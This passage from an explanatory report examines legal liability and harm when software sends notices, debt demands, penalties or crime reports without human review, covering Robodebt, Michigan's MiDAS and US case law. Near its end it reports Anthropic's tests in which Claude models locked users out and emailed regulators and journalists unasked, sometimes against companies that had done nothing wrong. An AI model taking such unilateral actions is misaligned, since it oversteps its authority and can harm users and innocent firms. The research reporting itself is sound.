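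The cost of the itch.io outage is unknown. PC Gamer wrote that the site lost hours of potential revenue and that its developers suffered too, but neither it nor the other reports gave a figure. None of the reports measured lost trust in Funko, BrandShield or the registrar, though the angry public reaction and Funko's conciliatory statement suggest that the toy company's reputation suffered, at least briefly. The evidence on contract notices is no better. A company could measure the effect of mistaken notices itself by comparing the renewal rates of suppliers who received one with those of suppliers who didn't.

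### False copyright notices

Lawmakers and courts dealt with unread mass notices long before AI agents existed. Under Section 512, which Congress added to the US Copyright Act in 1998, a copyright owner can send a platform a notice about online material, and the platform removes the material promptly to protect itself from liability. If the user replies with a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. A mistaken notice can keep lawful material offline for two weeks or more even if the user does everything right.

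Senders have relied heavily on automation, and a considerable share of their notices have been wrong. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the targeted material did not match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole set. Nearly 30% raised some question about their validity. These figures are about ten years old and come from simpler software than today's agents, so today's error rate may be higher or lower.

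Section 512(f) makes a sender liable for damages if it "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright. The best-known case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to a Prince song on YouTube. Universal Music had it removed. A Universal employee had watched the video to check how prominently the song featured, but the company's guidelines did not require him to consider fair use, the rule that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent.

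In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before it sends a notice. The owner needs only an honest belief that the use is unlawful, even if a court would have reached a different conclusion. An owner that never considers the question, or only pretends to, can be liable. Lenz could seek nominal damages even without a financial loss. The parties settled in 2018, 11 years after the removal.

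In the first version of its opinion, from September 2015, the court remarked that computer algorithms appeared to be a valid, good-faith way to process large volumes of content while considering fair use, but it deleted this passage when it amended the opinion in March 2016. The amended ruling neither approves nor forbids automated review. A company that lets an agent send copyright notices would have to explain who or what formed the honest belief, and the court left that question open.

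Because section 512(f) requires knowledge, it is most useful against deliberate lies, and a company that carelessly trusts its software is much harder to hold liable. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes fraudulent companies that automatically file huge numbers of false copyright complaints with Google, while each victim usually has to answer by hand. Gizmodo reports that YouTube has sued people who filed false complaints, including one who tried to extort money from *Minecraft* video makers. Section 512(f) also covers only statements made under the copyright procedure, so a phishing report to a registrar, such as the one Corcoran describes, would probably fall outside it.

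### Debt letters that no lawyer had read

American law on debt collection comes closer to requiring that someone read the message. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), Christ Clomon received a series of letters about a $9.42 debt to a magazine subscription company. Several carried the letterhead and printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the collection agency. Jackson had approved the standard wording and general procedure, but he had not looked at Clomon's file or decided that she should get a letter.

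The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. The appeals court found that the letters did this, because a lawyer's signature suggests that the lawyer has formed an opinion about the particular debtor's case. Clomon received $1,000 in damages, regardless of whether she owed the $9.42. Later courts described the requirement as "meaningful involvement" by the lawyer.

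Jackson's role resembles that of a compliance officer who approves an agent's instructions and templates and lets it send messages under her name. She has made a real decision about the system without considering the person who receives each notice. A company could easily call this human oversight, but under *Clomon* it was not enough for a lawyer's debt letter.

Collectors found a partial way around the rule. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the same appeals court accepted a letter on a law firm's letterhead that clearly stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account. The disclaimer kept the letter from misleading recipients about a lawyer's review, but it did not make the letter any more likely to be correct. A company could likewise state on the supplier's notice that an AI agent wrote it and nobody reviewed it. The supplier would then know that a phone call might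 settle the matter, but it would still face a deadline.

The Act protects consumers and doesn't apply to disputes between two businesses, so the invented supplier couldn't rely on it. It also doesn't apply outside the United States, so it didn't cover Australia's Robodebt scheme, which later sent debt notices to welfare recipients on a far larger scale.

### Whose message is it?

If the supplier complains, the company might reply that the AI agent sent the notice by mistake and that nobody had authorised it. Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. It told a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot.

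The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should trust one part of the site over another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it binds only the two parties.

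*Moffatt* helps the supplier more in establishing who is responsible for the notice than in winning compensation. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the victim reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt bought his tickets because he believed the chatbot. The supplier knows it is insured and never believed the notice, so it would struggle to show such reliance. Its bank believed there might be a default but lost nothing.

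American law reaches a similar answer on responsibility by treating the software as a tool. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Employers can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who acted entirely for his own purposes. The law firm argues that a company can't use this defence for its software, because the software has no legal existence apart from the company. The firm expects US courts to follow *Moffatt*.

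Statutes on electronic contracts also cover actions that nobody reviewed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person was aware of what they did. This rule doesn't directly cover a notice of default, which doesn't form a contract. But another section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary includes acts carried out through an electronic agent. A company is therefore unlikely to escape responsibility for a notice by proving that nobody checked it.

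The Act lets an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with such a program, for example by pressing the wrong button, undo the result if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly and meet certain other conditions. A business whose own program made the error has no equivalent right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

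A Singapore case shows how difficult that can be. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange, Quoine, reversed them, and the trader sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that the other side must have known about. Since only computers had taken part in the trades, the court looked at what the programmer of the trader's software had known. He had not foreseen that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing the trades. That software followed fixed rules. When a language model chooses its own steps, it is less clear whose knowledge should count, or whose honest belief should count under *Lenz*.

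New legislation may not help either. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would create civil and criminal liability for developers and users of agents that hack into systems, according to Dickinson Wright. But sending a notice of default from the company's own email account involves no hacking.

### What the vendor's contract leaves to the customer

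If a company bought its agent from a vendor, the vendor's terms usually rule out making the vendor pay for the damage. Meta's commercial terms, effective 30 October 2026, make business customers "solely responsible" for AI features and the resulting content, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. Separate terms for Meta's Business Agents, which can answer a company's customers on WhatsApp, require the business to cover Meta's losses and legal fees if someone brings a claim over the agent's use. They also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits as far as the law allows.

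Similar clauses were common before 2026. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer responsible for checking whether outputs are accurate and appropriate, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Archived terms from Anthropic leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate before using or sharing an output. These clauses don't require a person to read every notice, but they make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that it had no reason to consider whether someone should.

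A customer in the UK may have a limited claim against the vendor. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services. The duty concerns how the vendor developed the agent, for example whether it met the industry's usual standards, and doesn't guarantee that any particular output is right. Vendors often replace this duty with a standard of their own. If the vendor tested its agent properly and the agent still sent a wrong notice, the customer would probably recover nothing.

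Banks have begun to apply the same principle to customers who use their own AI agents. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, terms that Wells Fargo set for 24 November 2026 treat an agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them, even if the agent exceeds its mandate. A customer who withdraws the agent's permission must keep proof and remains liable until the bank has been told. Such terms are valid only as far as the law allows, and they leave difficult cases unresolved. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they ordered the agent to stop and it carried on.

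The hypothetical supplier has no contract with the company's vendor, so the vendor's terms don't take away any claim the supplier has against the company. They do determine whether the company or the vendor bears the cost. If the company had used a service on terms like those for Meta's Business Agents, and the supplier sued both the company and the vendor over the notice, the company might have to pay the vendor's legal fees as well as the supplier's damages.

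## What happened when governments removed the human check from enforcement?

Between 2013 and 2024, public agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan let software demand money from benefit recipients, accuse them of fraud or stop their payments without a person making the final decision. The software followed fixed rules and contained no language model, so it did not choose its own steps as an AI agent does. But these cases are the best-documented examples of notices and penalties issued in large numbers without review, because courts, auditors and a public inquiry later examined them.

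### Robodebt and the missing payslips

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the abstract of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department took a whole year's pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the "debt" came from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits.

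In an invented example, a student receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from July to December. She earns nothing in those months and reports that correctly. In January she leaves the benefit for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. Under the example's simplified rule, the benefit shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| Per fortnight | July to December, on the benefit | January to June, in the job |
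| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | A$75 | None |

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the tax year, which runs from July to June. The software averages this to A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights and treats her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she was on the benefit. It demands A$425 back for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing. The employer's figure and her own reports are both accurate, and a payslip showing that she started work in January would explain the difference.

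Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data only started an investigation, in which a compliance officer could ask the recipient and, if necessary, the employer for pay records. The department handled about 20,000 of these cases a year. The online version of the scheme began in 2016, and the department was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week, each asking the recipient to confirm or correct the income figure on a website. If the recipient didn't answer or couldn't produce the records, the software calculated a debt from their average income, without anyone asking the employer for them.

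A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but Robodebt made recipients disprove it, sometimes with payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. He adds that averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

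From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives slightly higher figures of A$1.76 billion and 440,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. A debt could be unlawful because the department lacked the evidence to claim it, so some of these people may have been overpaid, but income averaging can't show which ones.

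There was a reasonable argument for automating some of this work, because the department's 20,000 investigations a year left many mismatches unexamined, and some of those were genuine overpayments. But the department could probably have afforded a proper check. If an officer needed three hours per person to obtain and read the payslips, at A$80 an hour, checking 440,000 people would have cost about A$106 million, or 6% of the debts claimed, and kept roughly 180 full-time officers busy for the life of the scheme.

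### How Robodebt ended and what it cost

The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for another three years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, none of which stopped the scheme. Each successful appeal settled only one person's debt, and the software kept calculating the others the same way.

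After a recipient named Deanna Amato sued, the department recalculated her debt from her actual earnings and found that she owed almost nothing. Her lawsuit led the government to concede in the Federal Court in November 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish the debt, and the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. It named the removal of the human element at the outset as a key factor in the harm, and also blamed careless design and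 the suppression of concerns, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Officers ordered to accept the income averages would have raised the same false debts more slowly.

In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay more than A$720 million, drop demands for another A$400 million, and pay A$112 million in compensation, TRT World reports. The compensation came to about A$280 for each of 400,000 people. The claimants went back to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to a court's approval. The Independent puts the total redress, including cancelled and refunded debts, at about A$2.4 billion, which is more than the A$1.7 billion the government had introduced the scheme to recover.

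### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency made a similar mistake and added an accusation of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations about it. They alleged that the software spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, which could make truthful weekly reports look false. It then sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire, in some cases to an online account the worker no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud.

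A wage record can't show whether someone meant to deceive the agency. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, and that it had made matters worse by imposing large fines automatically. The fines could reach four times the amount in dispute.

Boing Boing (2016) reported that the agency's own review found 93% of the fraud findings it had re-examined to be false, which meant more than 20,000 actions against innocent people. Another 30,000 findings had not yet been reviewed. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, a 92% error rate among appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The appeals figure is weaker evidence about the whole system because people with a good case are more likely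 to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to those it accused, which left many innocent people unable to appeal in time.

Later figures allow a rare comparison between findings made with and without human involvement. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that about 85% of some 40,000 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 in which a person took some part. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the cases. An error rate of 44% is still very high for fraud accusations, so involving staff did not make the process reliable.

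Victims waited years for money. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state argued that they weren't entitled to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022, and the attorney general then agreed to pay $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reports. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The class has about 3,000 members, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), a small fraction of those wrongly accused, partly because the settlement covers only people from whom the state first took money after a cut-off date.

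### A human check that asked the wrong question

Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a staff member did look at each case, but the resulting decisions were still unlawful. Since 2018 the framework has set penalties for job seekers who miss appointments, don't apply for enough jobs or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. Employment companies contracted by the government, known as providers, record these failures. A job seeker with enough of them enters a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure could mean losing the benefit for at least four weeks and having to reapply for it.

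Before the software cancelled a payment, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. This sequence followed the original law, under which the agency "must" cancel the payment or impose a lesser penalty. Parliament changed "must" to "may" in April 2022.

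The new word meant that even if the job seeker had no excuse, somebody also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be for a person who missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Officers never considered this, and could not have, because recording the failure in the software triggered the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, therefore concluded in August 2025 that the cancellations were unlawful. Australian courts have not settled whether a person must always exercise such a discretion, but in these cases neither a person nor the software had exercised it.

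The change went unnoticed because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which drafted it, believed the new wording only reflected existing practice. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important", but raised no further concerns afterward. Inside DEWR, policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the consequences of the wording. Later quality checks were little help because DEWR tested the software against its own business rules. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law.

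The error produced 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service. Robodebt affected far more people, but each person here lost at least four weeks of a benefit that was already below the poverty line.

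Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman accepted that the position may have been unclear at first, but found that DEWR knew enough to act by March 2024, when it received draft legal advice. After the pause, another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different section of the law.

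The officers' check was still valuable for the question it did cover. Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone over the same period, and overturned 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. In roughly a fifth of the overturned cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another fifth, the person had confused the requirement with a similar one or made a mistake such as going on the wrong day. In 7% of these cases, there had been no failure. The officers learned this by asking, and most of it was unlikely to be in the provider's record.

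But the conversation came too late to protect the job seeker's income. In the Penalty Zone, the software suspended the payment as soon as the provider reported a failure, so people lost access to money while they waited to explain themselves. The Ombudsman recommended giving them five days to respond before their payment was suspended. The officer checked the case before the cancellation but after the suspension, which would already count as an outward action if an AI agent took it.

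### What Australia has changed since

DEWR began compensating people in 2025. By 1 December, it had paid 604 people A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each, roughly four weeks of benefit. It compensated only those whose payments would have continued if someone had applied the discretion properly. Anyone who disagreed or had further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to gather evidence and apply again. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because the agencies had made the error and then taken three years to deal with it.

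Faults in the system affected others besides the 964 people. An advocacy group's statement on Medianet says that DEWR later disclosed further failures affecting more than 10,000 people. According to the Ombudsman's summary, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

In December 2025 the government promised that human decision-makers would consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment (DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025)). It set aside A$44 million to repair the framework, most of it for these decision-makers (The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026)). Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026 (DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*). One cancels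 payments to people who don't complete a required step within four weeks of being suspended, and the other suspends payments to people who refuse work. DEWR expects the remaining penalties, including those for repeated failures, to return in early 2027. It is too early to know whether the new decision-makers will have the time and information to decide differently from the software.

### Queensland's cameras

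Queensland uses software to accuse people of offences on a large scale, but people look at the evidence first. Since July 2021, cameras have photographed drivers, and image-recognition AI has searched the pictures for mobile phones and unfastened seat belts, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Staff at an outside company review the pictures the AI flags. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined the programme. *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns*, a news report reposted by Seniors Discount Club, gives the audit's figures for 2024.

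| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Cases passed to human reviewers | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Fines | About 114,000 | About 4% |

If the AI had issued fines by itself with the same settings, there could have been about 24 times as many. Not all of the 96% of flagged cases that led to no fine were mistakes by the software. When people review every flagged picture, the state can have the AI flag doubtful ones, and a case can also be dropped for reasons unrelated to the picture. The AI also dismissed more than 205 million cases that no reviewer saw. Some of them must have shown real offences, but missing an offence doesn't lead to an unjustified fine.

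The check is quick because the reviewer can see most of the evidence in the photograph. If each case takes ten seconds, 2.7 million cases a year take 7,500 hours, or the work of four or five full-time staff. Checking a Robodebt case would have taken far longer because an officer would have had to obtain payslips from a former employer.

Queensland's auditors counted human review among the programme's safeguards, but found that the transport department had not fully assessed the ethical risks (Queensland Audit Office). The figures also don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong. Reviewers who look at thousands of similar pictures can become inattentive, and only a test using pictures with known answers would show how often that happens.

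### Why nobody stopped the errors sooner

The three benefit systems went wrong in ways that a suitable check could have caught, but the evidence needed was different in each.

| System | What a suitable check would have looked at | How long the error lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Payslips showing when the person had earned the money | More than four years, to November 2019 |
| MiDAS | Weekly earnings, and the worker's own explanation | About 22 months, to August 2015 |
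| Targeted Compliance Framework | The wording of the new law, and the job seeker's circumstances | About 27 months, to July 2024 |

An officer who had only the software's data would have stopped few of these errors. In the Robodebt example, the officer would have seen earnings of A$26,000 for a student who had reported none, which looks suspicious until someone finds the payslip. A manager who checked the invented supplier's notice only against the company's database would also approve it.

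The errors also lasted because the agencies treated successful challenges as individual cases. Tribunals kept rejecting averaged debts while the department kept sending new ones. DEWR had figures showing that officials overturned a large share of providers' decisions, but the Ombudsman could not find out how it used those figures. Someone has to count the reversals and have the authority to stop the system when they accumulate. Otherwise, a company could withdraw every mistaken notice of default that a supplier complains about while its agent keeps sending mistaken notices to others.

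Fixed rules made the damage easier to trace. DEWR could identify all 985 unlawful cancellations, and officials could start the Robodebt refunds from a list of debts based on averages. An AI agent's errors can differ from case to case, so investigators might have to reopen every file to find the people affected.

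## What goes wrong when software reports people to the authorities?

The invented café owner deposited £14,000 in cash and sent most of it to Italy. If her bank's agent sent a suspicious activity report (SAR) about her to the National Crime Agency, she would get no notice of it, unlike the invented supplier, which received a notice of default. Bank staff could commit a crime by telling her about the report. She might find out months later, when her payments stopped or the police called, or never.

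The bank also can't fully take the report back. Once it hears about the van and the espresso machine, it can send a correction, but the agency may already have passed the first version to a police force, and the bank can't find out who has read it. The authorities can then do things that no supplier or customer can, such as searching a home or asking a court to freeze an account.

### The duties that come with a SAR

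Under US Treasury rules, a bank must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve the proceeds of crime or an attempt to evade reporting rules. It must also report a payment that is just unusual for the customer, but only if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. If the customer had already sent an invoice that explained the payment and the agent filed a report without opening it, the bank would be reporting her without proper grounds.

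The threshold is lower in English law. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal defined suspicion as a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, though a vague unease is not enough. This test does little to restrain an agent that leans towards reporting, because a language model can produce a plausible account of wrongdoing for almost any large payment.

A US bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) after it first detects facts that may justify one, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. According to the manual for US bank examiners, the clock starts when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something; a flag from monitoring software isn't enough. An agent blurs this distinction because it is software that also does the review. If it concludes on 1 March that a transfer looks like laundering, and an analyst opens the file on 25 March, the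 bank may then have 30 days left or only six. The rule's wording doesn't settle which.

The bank must also keep the SAR secret, along with any information that would reveal its existence. An agent that both investigates alerts and answers customers' emails could break this rule by explaining in too much detail why a payment is late. If the agent runs on another company's model, the bank must also make sure that the company keeps its logs confidential and that its staff don't disclose the SAR.

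US law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports to the authorities, but courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, required a good-faith suspicion that someone might have broken the law. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), the Second Circuit found no such condition in the statute. If an agent wrote and filed a report alone, a court that followed *Lopez* would have to decide whose good faith counts.

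An English case suggests how hard it could be for a bank to defend an AI agent's report in court. HSBC delayed several transfers by a customer, Jayesh Shah, while it reported its suspicions and waited for the authorities' consent. He sued for more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank could have to prove at trial that it had really suspected him. HSBC won in 2012 after its money laundering reporting officer gave evidence and the judge believed him. A bank whose agent had formed the suspicion would have no such witness and could produce only the agent's log.

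Banks are protected from lawsuits over the reports they file, so they have little reason to hold back a doubtful one. So far, the hours an analyst needs to write each report have somewhat limited how many banks file. An agent that drafts the text in seconds removes much of that limit, even if a person still submits the report.

### Four files that nobody at Google had opened

Technology companies automated reports of child abuse images years before banks had AI agents. US law doesn't require email providers to search for these images, but a provider that learns of apparent ones must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the tips to the police. In June 2015, Google's software identified four such images attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account and automatically sent a report with the files, which no Google employee had opened.

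According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software relies on earlier human judgments. Employees trained by lawyers look at an image, and if they judge it to be apparent child abuse, the software calculates its hash value, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The software then looks for the same hash value among files that users upload. As far as the court could tell, Google kept the hash values but not the original images. Its report therefore gave the police a category code for each file but no description of what the file showed.

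NCMEC didn't open the files either. A police agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of them to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. Officers found thousands of abuse images, including the four that Google had reported. A court sentenced Wilson to 11 years in prison.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't bind private companies. If a company has already searched something and hands it over, the police may repeat that search without a warrant as long as they don't search more than the company did. The dispute was over whether Google's scan counted as looking at Wilson's files.

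The Ninth Circuit held that it didn't. It compared the case with one from 1980, in which a misdelivered package contained films in boxes with explicit labels. The recipients read the labels but didn't watch the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to screen them. Google's code was also just a label, and a less informative one. By opening the files, the agent learned what they showed and intruded on Wilson's privacy in a way nobody had before. The government replied that an employee had once seen the same images, but the court answered that the employee had looked at someone else's copies, which did not affect Wilson's rights in his own. Without the agent's descriptions of the files, the warrant application was too weak, so the court vacated the conviction.

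Google's software had been right about Wilson. The lack of human review harmed the prosecution this time, whereas in most of the earlier cases it harmed the person accused. The police could fairly easily have avoided the problem by asking for a warrant before opening the files, as the San Diego unit now does when nobody at the provider has viewed them. The court added that more information about Google's screening might have been enough to justify a warrant.

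Other appeal courts have disagreed about whether police need that warrant:

| Court | Case | Warrant needed to open a matched file? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenth Circuit | *Ackerman* (2016) | Left open | NCMEC had also opened the email and three files that the software had not matched |
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No | Opening the file only confirmed what the match suggested |
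| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No | The defendant had not challenged the reliability of the matching |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes | Nobody had viewed the defendant's own files |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes | Google had viewed only the original file, which wasn't the defendant's |

A California state court approved the search of Wilson's four images in 2020, a year before the federal court rejected it. In *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit accepted that a match may well justify a warrant, so an unreviewed report can still help the police.

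These rulings concern exact or near-exact copies of files that a person once examined. When an AI system flags a new image or infers fraud from a set of emails, no person has previously judged the same material, so the Sixth Circuit's argument from reliability would be harder to make. *Wilson* would probably not help a bank customer, though, because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the financial records they share with their bank. The Court has since become more reluctant to extend that idea to new technology.

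### More tips than investigators can use

NCMEC's system handled 18.4 million tips in 2018, according to the Ninth Circuit. At a New Mexico trial under way in early 2026, an abuse investigator testified that Meta's use of AI to flag material was inundating investigators with false claims and taking time away from real cases. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* relays this testimony from other published reports. This is a second-hand account of one witness's experience, so it can't show what share of the tips is wrong.

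The same story shows how a false flag can harm a user. Meta permanently disabled the accounts of a Maryland high-school student, told her that she had sexually exploited a minor, and said she couldn't ask for another review. She says she mostly posted her artwork. Another young woman lost the account where she posted pictures of her dogs, and Meta apologised only after a television station took up her case. Meta warns users that it reports child exploitation to NCMEC, so someone who gets her account back may still be the subject of a report she can't see.

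When a crime is rare, even accurate software produces many false reports. In a hypothetical example, a company scans 100 million new images, of which 1,000 show abuse. The software finds 990 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, which adds about 10,000 false reports. Only 9% of the reports are then correct. Employees who looked at each flagged image for 30 seconds could remove most of the false reports in about 92 hours. If the company instead sent every report without review, and investigators spent an hour on a warrant application for each, the false reports alone would take about 10,000 hours.

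The company saves very little compared with the burden it puts on the police. But viewing such images can damage employees' health, which is a good reason not to make them view every file. When a file exactly matches one that people have already classified, another human review adds little except the legal advantage that *Wilson* describes. The case for human review is much stronger when software judges an image that nobody has seen before.

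### Agents that report without being asked

Google and Meta built their systems to send reports. In May 2025, Anthropic described a model that did so unasked, in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's tests and risks. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model frequently took drastic steps in scenarios where it found egregious wrongdoing by its users, had command-line access, and had an instruction such as "take initiative". These steps included locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic advised caution with instructions like "take initiative".

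In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found manipulated clinical trial data. It sent detailed documentation to the Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) later examined what triggers these reports. One AI model simulated a company, including its staff and files, and the model under test worked there as an agent. The tested model had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in the files. The researchers avoided instructions such as "ensure regulatory compliance" and used milder goals, such as putting patients' wellbeing first. Another model scored each run, and the researchers counted only the most extreme cases.

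Models were much more likely to report when they worked autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing. When they had a user to report back to, they usually told only that user. They also tended to raise the matter inside the company unless its leaders were clearly involved. Suggestive remarks in the files, such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", measurably affected only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1.

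The most worrying result for compliance work came from scenarios in which the company had done nothing wrong. In one, a company pumped clean water into the sea. Its files described this as safe but also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps". Some models still tried to alert outsiders, though less often than when there was real wrongdoing. Anthropic suspects they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. Real company files contain many cautious emails about appearances, so an agent that reacts to tone could report a firm that has done nothing wrong.

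### Newer models, and what counts as a report

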